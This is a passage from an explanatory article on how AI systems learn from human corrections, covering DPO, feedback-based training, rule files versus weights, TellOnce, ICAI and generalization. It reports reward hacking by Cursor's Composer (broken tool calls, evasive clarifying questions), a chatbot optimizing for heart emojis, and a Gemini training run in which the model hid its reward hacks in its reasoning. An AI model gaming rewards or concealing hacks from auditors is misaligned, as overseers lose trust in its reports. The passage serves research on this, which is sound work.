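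Nobody can compute the solution directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution by trial and error. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, the software subtracts the penalty from each score, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

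### DPO: the same target without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the exact solution and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the part that nobody can compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a score that the language model itself supplies, namely how much likelier it has become to write a text than the starting model was. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that training can reduce directly on the stored pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen text and $y_r$ the rejected one:

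$$-\ln \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

For each pair, the software computes how likely both texts are under the current model and under a frozen copy of the starting model. It then adjusts the weights to make the chosen text more likely and the rejected one less likely. The adjustment is larger when the current model ranks the pair badly, so pairs it already ranks correctly soon stop affecting the weights. With the 100 editors, training settles when the odds of "in which" have grown by a factor of $(7/3)^\beta$, the same target as before.

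DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two texts' likelihoods, so training can make both less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert notes that the lost probability may go to outputs that appear nowhere in the data, with effects that researchers don't understand well. In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. In several later comparisons it did slightly worse, perhaps because it learns from a fixed set of old outputs instead of the model's current ones. Developers still use it widely because it is much simpler, and Lambert judges that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

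According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO-style training now consist of choices made by a strong AI model rather than by people, and that model has its own biases, such as favoring long answers.

### What survives in the weights

Preference training keeps some information that written rules usually drop, such as how strongly a group prefers one option over another. If 95% of editors want safety warnings in full and 70% want "in which", the reward gaps are 2.94 and 0.85, a difference the rule file doesn't record.

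Training can also pick up patterns that nobody has named. This is the main argument for it, since an editor may reliably prefer one leaflet to another without being able to explain why. But some of these patterns are unwanted. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained models for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They removed pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emoji, because the reward model might otherwise learn to score answers on those features instead of quality.

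Preference training discards the annotator's reason for a choice even when the annotator has written it down. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, studied models that learn to judge which of two answers is better. The standard method rewards these models only for picking the same answer as the annotator and ignores the annotator's explanation, so a model that picks the right answer for a bad reason still gets the full reward.

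Preference training also discards information about who made each correction, because the Bradley-Terry model has no term for the person choosing. Seventy editors who always want "in which" and 30 who never do produce the same training signal as 100 editors who each want it 70% of the time, although a company might want to treat these cases very differently.

Preference training can partly recover a correction's scope, meaning the contexts where it applies. The reward depends on the prompt, so a model can learn that people want formal wording in leaflets and casual wording in text messages, provided the data contain both. If the editors corrected only leaflets, the pairs don't show whether they would want "in which" in an email, and the model's wording in emails will depend on how training happened to generalize.

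### Training on comments

A comment can supply the missing reason if training uses it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, ranks methods by how much of a comment they preserve, with preference training at the bottom because it reduces a judgement to one number. An early alternative was to have a model revise its answer to follow the comment and then train on the revision, as CH-Wang's team did with annotators' complaints. The comment shapes the revision but doesn't appear in the training data. Later methods include it, so the model learns how a comment relates to the change it calls for. The survey warns that such models may also learn to follow incorrect comments.

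*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on answers and the feedback each one received. The model learns which kinds of answers get which kinds of comments, and a developer can then ask it for the kind of answer that gets praise.

Another approach trains the model to predict without a hint what it would predict with one. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its coding agent this way. When the agent makes a mistake during a long task, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a short hint at that point, for example a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability. Training then adjusts the weights, using only that turn, so that the model's probabilities without the hint move closer to those with it. Cursor trains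 on the specific turn because one bad call among hundreds would barely affect a single score for the whole task.

Hong and colleagues trained their judges in a similar way, using the one or two sentences in which annotators had explained their choices. On subjective categories, these judges scored 2 to 9 percentage points higher than judges trained only on the choices. On objective ones, such as mathematics and code, the two groups did about equally well. That makes sense if judges mainly learn from the explanations which standard to apply, since in mathematics the standard is obvious.

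In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) ran the most direct test of how much a model can learn from comments. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write 1,000-word short stories. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce. It wrote a detailed critique of each story it read, then gave a score out of 100. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, the proxy reward model, scored the many stories that Claude Opus 4.1 never read.

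The training ran in rounds:

1. The expert graded 3,000 stories, and the researchers fine-tuned the proxy on the results.
2. The writing model trained against the proxy's scores for 500 steps.
3. The expert graded 1,500 new stories by the improved writing model.
4. The researchers updated the proxy with these and continued training the writing model.

Fresh grades are necessary because a model trained against an imperfect proxy eventually learns to score well on the proxy while its stories get worse. Ye and Benton trained the writing model directly on the expert's own scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings and raised its stories' scores by 39 points. They then calculated how much of that gain each of the other methods achieved with fewer gradings.

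One version of the proxy learned from complete gradings, which included the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score. Another version received only the critique. It first graded each story with the critique in its prompt. The researchers discarded any gradings that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to produce the remaining ones without the critique in its prompt. Both versions closed about 80% of the gap, so the proxy learned about as much from the critiques alone as from complete gradings.

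Training a proxy only to predict the expert's scores, without comments, worked much worse. That proxy had nearly seven times as much data, but within 200 steps of every round, the writing model's proxy score was rising while its stories got worse.

Ye and Benton also tried to keep the expert's lessons as text. They had a strong model turn 10 of the expert's gradings into a rubric, then put the rubric in the proxy's prompt. This closed at most 35% of the gap, and rewriting the rubric in later rounds helped little. The comparison isn't even, because the rubric method used fewer expert gradings than fine-tuning. But the pattern was similar when Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for alignment experiments. Fine-tuning the proxy closed the whole gap there, while rubrics did no better than a plain grading prompt.

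The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Its expert was an AI model that wrote long critiques on demand, which contain far more information than a user's comment such as "too long". The writing model never received the comments. It was trained on the proxy's scores, so the reasons in the comments improved the proxy's grading but reached the writing model only as a single number.

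### Training on live user feedback

Companies with many users can skip hired annotators and train on what users do. Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. As of September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next training step.

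They illustrate the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted, without being given a rule about when to make one. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions was therefore almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main gain was fewer unwanted ones.

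Cursor later extended this to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before release. In live comparisons, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

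The training also taught Composer ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers noticed the second problem from how often the agent edited code, and they changed the reward.

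Reactions to a chatbot are an even less reliable guide than accepted code. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so the team built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. With a high weight on this reward, the chatbot received 28% more hearts in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much weight on hearts could also lead the chatbot to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

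Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, were more cautious with such signals. Over 15 generations of their chat models, they based their main reward on trained annotators' choices, because user behaviour remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried five user signals and kept two, whether the user continued the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs up. They used these two only to select examples for fine-tuning.

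## Whether written rules show what a system will do

Anyone can read a rule file, which isn't possible with a model's weights. But reading is only part of an audit. To audit its assistant, the leaflet company would have to read the lesson the system drew from the editors' corrections, trace it to the specific corrections behind it, use it to predict how the assistant will write the next leaflet, and then check that prediction against the leaflet.

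The case for written rules often goes straight from reading to predicting. That step depends on four premises:

1. The file correctly states what the people who made the corrections wanted.
2. The rules settle what the system should do in a new case.
3. The system does what the rules require.
4. Nothing outside the file has much effect on the behaviour.

If all four hold, someone who reads the file knows how the system will behave. Experiments suggest each holds only in part.

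### Reading a rule and finding its source

A reader can see what a rule requires, but not whether the person who made the correction wanted that. Zhou and colleagues tested how often rules match what users wanted in TellOnce, their system for turning users' corrections of coding agents into rules. They took 24 behaviours that recur in real correction logs and worded each as an instruction in eight different ways. Of these 192 instructions, 120 expressed a lasting wish, 48 applied only to the task at hand, and 24 left it unclear when the behaviour should apply.

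TellOnce correctly saved none of the 48 temporary instructions and held back all 24 unclear ones. It saved 113 of the 120 lasting ones. Two independent judges agreed that the behaviour, scope and trigger were right in 105 of the 120 cases, so the system lost or distorted about one lasting instruction in eight. The result also depends on which model writes the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, held back only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions. All the instructions tested were given in words, and a system that has to guess the rule from an edit or a choice has much less information.

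An auditor can trace a written rule to its source, but only if someone has recorded the link. TellOnce stores the user's feedback with each rule and requires a supporting quotation from the user for every change to a rule. The team that Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe notes by hand which review comment prompted a rule. ICAI could offer more, because its test step works out which choices each principle gets right or wrong. If the leaflet company had asked its editors to choose between wordings, an auditor could use the test results to find the 30 who chose the final preposition.

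The company's three-line file contains no such links, and neither do weights. Training adjusts the same set of numbers slightly for every pair, and nothing in the finished model connects a habit to the pairs that caused it.

### Several constitutions for the same choices

A link to the original corrections doesn't show that the rule was anyone's reason for making them. In the leaflet example, "the room in which you are working" avoids the final preposition in "the room you are working in", but it is also more formal and one word longer. If 70 editors choose it, a rule against final prepositions, a rule in favour of formal wording and a rule in favour of longer sentences all fit their choices equally well.

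The three rules make different predictions about the next leaflet. If the assistant has to choose between "keep away from kids" and "keep away from children", the rule about formality favours "children", the rule about prepositions doesn't apply, and the rule about word count favours neither because the phrases are the same length. To decide which rule is right, the company would have to ask the editors or find pairs in which the rules favour different wordings, since more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

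Clifford and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They ran ICAI twice on PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, using a different LLM each time. An LLM judge predicted 65.7% of choices it had not seen when given the principles from DeepSeek v3.1, and 66.0% when given those from GPT-4o mini. The two sets of principles had little in common. The DeepSeek set favoured answers that show understanding of the user's concern, pay attention to relationships and stay in character. The GPT-4o mini set favoured answers that invite the user to say more, give practical advice about cash flow and avoid mentioning earlier failures with a recipe.

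The researchers picked this pair of runs because the scores were so close, so the pair shows that this can happen but not how often. A company that had run only one of them would have had a plausible account of its users' values, without knowing that a very different account fitted just as well. Several features of such data make this likely. Good answers tend to be better in many ways at once, so different principles favor the same answers. Many principles apply to only a few pairs, so replacing one with another barely changes a constitution's score. Both constitutions also left about a third of the choices unexplained, and those choices may reflect reasons that neither one mentions.

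### From a list of principles to a decision

Suppose the company's file is right about what the editors want. The assistant has written two drafts of a leaflet. Draft A is concise and never ends a sentence with a preposition, but it shortens a safety warning. Draft B gives the warning in full, but it contains an unnecessary paragraph about the company's history and ends a sentence with a preposition. The rules on brevity and prepositions favour A, and the rule on warnings favours B. The file doesn't settle which draft is better.

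Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles isn't enough to make decisions, and they divide the process into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles from people's choices. An annotator takes one principle at a time and decides whether it favours the first output, the second or neither. An executor combines those votes into a decision. In ICAI and similar methods, the executor is usually an LLM that receives the whole list and chooses the better output overall.

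Other executors are much easier to inspect. A majority vote counts how many principles favour each output, so it would choose draft A, with the shortened warning. A priority vote follows whichever applicable principle has matched people's choices most often, so it would choose B if 95% of the editors' choices support full warnings and 70% support "in which". An LLM would probably choose B too, because it has learned elsewhere that safety matters more than style, but that reason would be in its weights and not in the file.

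To measure how much the executor matters, Clifford and colleagues combined three datasets of human choices with six LLMs, giving 18 combinations. For each combination, they built a constitution of 30 principles and applied it with five executors to pairs they had not used to choose the principles. They did this for both ICAI and ICAI+, a refined version of the method. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations, in percent.

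| Executor | Matches people (ICAI) | Matches people (ICAI+) | Agrees with LLM judge (ICAI) | Agrees with LLM judge (ICAI+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| One decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

With ICAI's principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs. Someone who predicted the judge's decisions by counting the constitution's principles on each side would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. If the two executors made their mistakes independently, their accuracy scores imply that they would agree on only about 53% of pairs. The text therefore does carry information, but it leaves a lot for the executor to decide.

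The LLM judge scored highest, but Clifford and colleagues point out that an LLM can ignore a useless principle, interpret a vague one generously and fill gaps with its own preferences. This can raise its score, but it makes the constitution a worse explanation of the decisions. Findeis and colleagues had already found that an LLM judge matches people's choices most of the time without any constitution, so some of the accuracy doesn't depend on the written principles.

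ICAI+ is designed to leave less for the executor to decide. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 pairs and drops it early if it rarely applies or does little better than chance. If a principle is only moderately accurate, an LLM reviews cases where it worked or failed and rewrites it, often by adding an exception. On one dataset, ICAI's principles included a preference for more specific hashtags. A typical ICAI+ principle was to prefer concrete details about features, except when the user asks for brevity.

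These refinements raised agreement between the LLM judge and the majority vote to 78.4%, although the margins of error before and after (about four points each way) overlap. The majority vote became almost as accurate as the judge. A company could therefore switch to the majority vote, whose every decision it can explain, and lose very little accuracy on this kind of data.

Even a simple executor can be hard to read when it is written as a decision tree. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points to reproduce a majority vote among $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd. With 29 principles, that means at least 16,384 end points, although the voting procedure can be described in one sentence. A tree small enough to read can consult only a few principles before each decision, which may be why single trees did worst.

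The executor adds uncertainty, and so does disagreement between models about what a single principle means. The researchers took 10 principles from each of the six LLMs and had all six apply them. When two models both judged that an ICAI principle applied, they agreed on which output it favoured 72.2% of the time. The refined version, ICAI+, raised this only to 73.0%. A model that applied the same principles twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, even though the researchers had set the randomness of its output to zero.

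So roughly one vote in five was unstable within one model, and changing models added another seven or eight percentage points of disagreement. A company that replaces the model behind its assistant may get different behaviour from the same rule file, so the company would have to test the rules again after every change of model.

These results come from broad principles about the quality of chat answers, such as preferring more professional language. A ban on ending sentences with prepositions leaves far less to interpret, and two models would probably agree on how to apply it nearly every time. A system's behaviour is therefore easier to predict from a narrow rule than from one that asks for judgement.

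Swapping executors also tests the rules. If a decision changes when a majority vote replaces the LLM judge, or when another model applies the same principles, the rules don't fully determine the decision. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging such cases for people to examine before anyone trains a model on the data. In the leaflet example, the company would find the draft with the shortened warning and could then decide how to rank the rules.

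### Whether agents follow rules they can see

Even an unambiguous rule doesn't show what a system will do if the system ignores it. Zhou and colleagues call the difference between having a preference available and acting on it the access–compliance gap. They measured it using 32 transcripts, each roughly a million tokens long, of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. In these transcripts they found 142 cases where the user corrected something an agent had done.

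They built 19 new tasks from these cases and removed the user's preference from each request. They then wrote 29 checks by hand, such as one for whether the agent deleted its temporary files before finishing. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

| What the agent received | Share of checks passed |
|---|---|
| No information about preferences | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory tool | 42.5% |
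| Only the written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope, plus checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

The agents passed only 55.0% of the checks on the file of 29 rules, so an auditor who read the file and expected full compliance would have been wrong about 45% of them. The agents would have passed 31.6% with no rules at all, so the file accounts for only about 23 points, and the rest came from habits the models already had. This counts against the premise that little outside the file matters. The flipped-data test by Findeis and colleagues also counts against it, since written principles moved GPT-4o's decisions only part of the way from its default preferences.

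The agents often acknowledged a correction, or repeated the rule in their plans, and then delivered work that violated it. Sometimes they recognized the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. Showing them only the relevant rules made no real difference, so the number of rules in the prompt doesn't seem to have been the problem.

With explicit scope and checks, the agents passed 70.1% of the 29 checks per model, about four or five more than with all the rules as text. The test is small, and all the preferences come from one user. It also changed two things at once, giving the agents more precise rules and using software to check their work.

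### How TellOnce turns rules into checks

TellOnce first checks whether a message contains a lasting correction and how far it applies. "Refactor this file" is a task. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary limit. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project. TellOnce uses the recent conversation to identify what the user is referring to, but the rule must be based on the user's own words. If the meaning or scope is still unclear, TellOnce doesn't activate a rule.

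Next, TellOnce compares the correction with its existing rules. It can keep a rule, revise it, replace it or add a new one, but it may remove a requirement only if the user takes it back. If a user who normally wants short answers asks for more detail "this time", the stored rule stays the same, but it changes if the user asks for more detail "from now on". In 16 held-out cases from real logs, TellOnce chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 of those it also identified the right rule to update.

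It then tries to turn the rule into a check, with four possible results:

- Simple rules that apply everywhere, such as a word limit, get a short program that tests them.
- Rules that need interpretation get a written specification for an LLM to apply. It states when the rule applies, what evidence the LLM needs and what counts as a violation.
- Clear rules that software can't check reliably remain as guidance for the agent.
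- Ambiguous rules stay inactive, and the agent never sees them.

Suppose a user asks the agent to preserve comments that explain why a workaround exists. One such comment explains that the program retries a connection because an old server drops idle ones. The agent passes the check if it rewords the comment, but fails if it keeps the retry and deletes the explanation. If the checker can't see the original comment, the result is "unknown", which does not count as obeying the rule.

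TellOnce tests each check before using it. An LLM writes three to nine examples, including cases that obey the rule, cases that break it and cases where it doesn't apply. A separate LLM call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels match the intended answers and the check gives the right result on every example.

Many useful rules never get a working check. In a separate test with 31 clearly specified rules, 19 could not be judged reliably from what the software could observe while the agent worked, and TellOnce correctly declined to write checks for them. Of the other 12, only 8 received a check that passed all its tests. TellOnce could therefore verify about a quarter of the rules, although a person could read all 31.

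During a task, the software can run checks before the agent acts, after it produces a file, and before it replies. The software can block an action or request a revision, up to three times per user message in the main tests. The hooks in Claude Code serve the same purpose.

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system on two benchmarks. In ClawArena, agents answer questions and do tasks in a workspace whose files change over time. In the part of MemoryArena they used, agents plan group trips. Three simulated users, each with a hidden list of preferences, corrected the agents on learning tasks. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the percentage of questions on which an agent broke at least one applicable preference.

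| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | All rules as text | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 86.3 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

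TellOnce had the fewest violations in all six settings. The violation rate of PGMem, the best competing memory system, was 3.0 to 42.3 percentage points higher. TellOnce's task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competitor's, so obeying the preferences did little harm to task performance.

The column for rules as text shows results using the rules that TellOnce had learned, without any checks. The rules alone beat PGMem in five of the six settings, so much of the benefit came from writing down clear rules. Checks helped most on ClawArena, where they cut Luna's violations from about half of the questions to about a third, but they made only a small difference in the travel tasks. Even with checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke a preference on more than two thirds of ClawArena questions, so the same kind of rule file can describe one model's behaviour fairly well and another's badly.

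TellOnce may work less well in practice. The same LLM, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the checks, applied them, simulated the users and scored the results. If it gets a preference wrong, the agent may revise its work to fit the error and then get credit for it. The simulated users are also only a rough substitute for real ones. In a comparison with five AI researchers, the simulator was good at predicting when they would make a correction, but it identified the preference behind the correction only 66.8% of the time. The team's Claude Code plugin is also more limited than the experimental version. It can block a reply that fails a programmed check, but a failed LLM check only produces an alert for later.

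An agent also may not receive every relevant rule that an auditor reads in the file, and this gap widens as the file grows. TellOnce selects the rules that seem relevant to each task. It found 93.3% of the relevant rules with 47 rules in the file, but only 80.0% with 497.

### Auditing weights

When the lesson is in the weights, auditors have no rule to read, so they need another way to find out what the model learned. The most direct way is to test its behaviour. The leaflet company could ask its trained assistant for 300 leaflets and count how often it writes "in which" or shortens a warning. It could then repeat the test with emails to see whether either habit spreads, and change one detail of the request at a time to see what triggers it.

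Such tests measure what the company cares about, and they don't depend on anyone having described the lesson correctly. But their results are only statistical. If none of the 300 leaflets contains a shortened warning, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1% (roughly three divided by the number of tests). That could still mean up to 100 shortened warnings in 10,000 leaflets. The result also applies only to the current version of the model and to requests similar to those in the test. Cursor has released new versions of its coding agent about every five hours, which leaves little time for thorough testing.

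Someone has to think of a behaviour before they can test for it. Cursor's engineers were already tracking how often Composer edited code, which is how they noticed that it was asking questions to avoid risky edits. A written rule is useful even when the system doesn't reliably obey it, because an auditor can use it to decide what to test. TellOnce's checks, for example, are behavioural tests that come from rules and run while the agent works.

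Auditors can also study the preference data before anyone trains on it, for example with ICAI. The induced principles give a rough idea of what the model will learn to imitate, though it is uncertain which principles are the right ones. Clifford and colleagues point to an alternative, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to describe preference data instead of asking an LLM to propose principles.

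A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret because each number responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each list from a few features drawn from a large set. Many of these features respond to one recognizable kind of text, such as jokes or computer code. Researchers can then look for features that are more active in the outputs people chose than in those they rejected. This can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to look for, such as a preference for formal wording.

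*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the same technique to a reward model, the kind of model that learns from such choices. The method collects the texts that activate each feature, has GPT-4o describe what they have in common, and sorts the features by whether they are associated with human approval or disapproval. One feature associated with approval responds to calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning, and another responds to ethical topics such as privacy and respect.

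*SparseRM* (2025) examines the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. In Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, four of the top ten features clearly concern whether a statement is correct, including one labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks". The other six are less directly related to truth, so the model's judgments of truthfulness may depend partly on style.

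These labels have some of the same weaknesses as an induced constitution. An LLM or a person writes them after looking at examples, and several descriptions may fit. There are also far too many features for anyone to check by hand. A description of the data or the reward model also leaves out some of what determines the final model's behavior. For example, how often the leaflet assistant writes "in which" depends partly on how hard the developer pushes toward high reward, which an auditor who had only the data could not see.

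Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Auditors can read this reasoning too, but training can make it misleading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), from a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google analysed it for reward hacks, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, like the broken tool calls that Composer learned to make.

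During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. An auditor reading the first model's reasoning would have concluded that it was hacking less, even though its hacks were becoming more common.

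## How a lesson carries over to new cases

A correction generalizes well if the system applies its lesson in every new case where the person would want it, and nowhere else. Suppose the leaflet company starts using its assistant for contracts, comments in its website's code and letters of condolence. The editors have only corrected leaflets, mostly by shortening them.

They would probably want some of that brevity in the new documents. In a contract, a sentence that repeats an earlier one can go, but the clause that limits the company's liability has to stay. A code comment that restates the code is clutter, but one that explains a workaround may save the next programmer a day of work. A condolence letter can be short, but it should keep the personal memory that makes it worth sending.

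The lesson can go wrong in three ways:

- It reaches too little. Leaflets get shorter, but contracts still repeat themselves.
- It reaches too much. The condolence letter shrinks to two sentences.
- It fixes on the wrong feature. Suppose the assistant's leaflets usually ended with a paragraph about the company's history, and the editors nearly always cut it. The system could learn to drop the last paragraph of any document. In leaflets, this would look just like a sense of brevity. In a contract, the last paragraph may state which country's law applies.

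How a written rule applies to a new case depends on its wording and on how the model understands it. To apply "Cut whatever the customer does not need" to a condolence letter, the model has to work out who counts as the customer and what a grieving family needs. A capable model will probably manage, because its original training included many such letters. A weaker one may take the rule literally or ignore it. Either way, an editor can limit the rule by adding "in leaflets".

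Training spreads a lesson through whatever the old and new cases have in common inside the model. Let $f(x)$ measure how strongly the model favours a shorter text for request $x$. A small training step on one leaflet request $x$ shifts the weights in the direction that raises $f(x)$. Its effect on another request $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta f(x') \approx \eta\ \nabla f(x') \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\nabla f$ lists how much each weight affects $f$. The product is large when both requests depend on the same weights in the same way. In that case, correcting a leaflet also shortens condolence letters, whether or not anyone wants that. Nobody chooses this overlap, and reading the corrections doesn't reveal it.

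### The same material in the prompt and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of learning by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The material gave the name before the description, and in the test the model had to supply the name from the description.

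With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model got nearly every answer right. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it got almost none, because it always gave other names that it had learned to produce after a description. The lesson did not carry over far enough, since the model could use each fact only in the direction it had practised. Similarly, a leaflet assistant might learn to write short leaflets without being able to point out the padding in somebody else's draft.

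Putting the training material in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues also built a system of facts about 110 categories, using made-up words so that the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversed facts in this system, perhaps because related facts supported the same conclusions. When the training material contained only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest, putting the material in the prompt helped very little.

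Lampinen's team found a way to fix much of the weakness in fine-tuning. They had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them, then added these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked about as well as putting the documents in the prompt, and sometimes better. The leaflet company could have a model write out what the editors' cuts imply for contracts and letters, although fine-tuning would also train any wrong inferences into the weights.

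Fine-tuning can also tie a lesson to the format of the training examples. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) describes teaching a very small model six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, from 16 examples each. The model scored 89.3% with the examples in its prompt and 86.5% to 88.2% when trained on them by four different methods. When the same questions were asked in a different format, the model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%, but a model trained with one of the four methods, a small update to a single layer, fell to 48%.

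Fine-tuning does better when there are many examples and the new cases resemble them. Ghosh, Das and colleagues tested this in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), using artificial languages in which a grammar determines which strings of symbols are valid. This let them control exactly how much the test cases differed from the training cases. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, up to 1,024 valid strings. A model counted as having learned a language if it gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

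Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when both methods used the same number of strings, although three models with about 7 billion weights scored nearly as well with the prompt alone.

Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the altered languages. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods did well only on the language closest to the original. This result may not hold for ordinary language, because on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning also did better on unfamiliar material.

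These experiments compare training against putting facts or examples in the prompt, not against written rules. The RIMRULE tests by Gao, Yao and colleagues did use written rules, and fine-tuning also lost its lead on unfamiliar tools there, but on only one of the two benchmarks. Training on thousands of edits would probably give the leaflet company the best leaflets, but good leaflets are weak evidence of how well the assistant would write contracts.

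### Evolving prompts against reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that rewriting a model's prompt can work better than training its weights. In GEPA, a model attempts a few tasks with the current prompt. Another model call then reads the record of what happened, including any error messages or comments, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a separate set of tasks. It picks the next prompt to improve from those that score best on at least one of these separate tasks, because always building on the prompt with the best average tends to get the search stuck on one idea.

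The table compares GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that MAC also competed against, on the model Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
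| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
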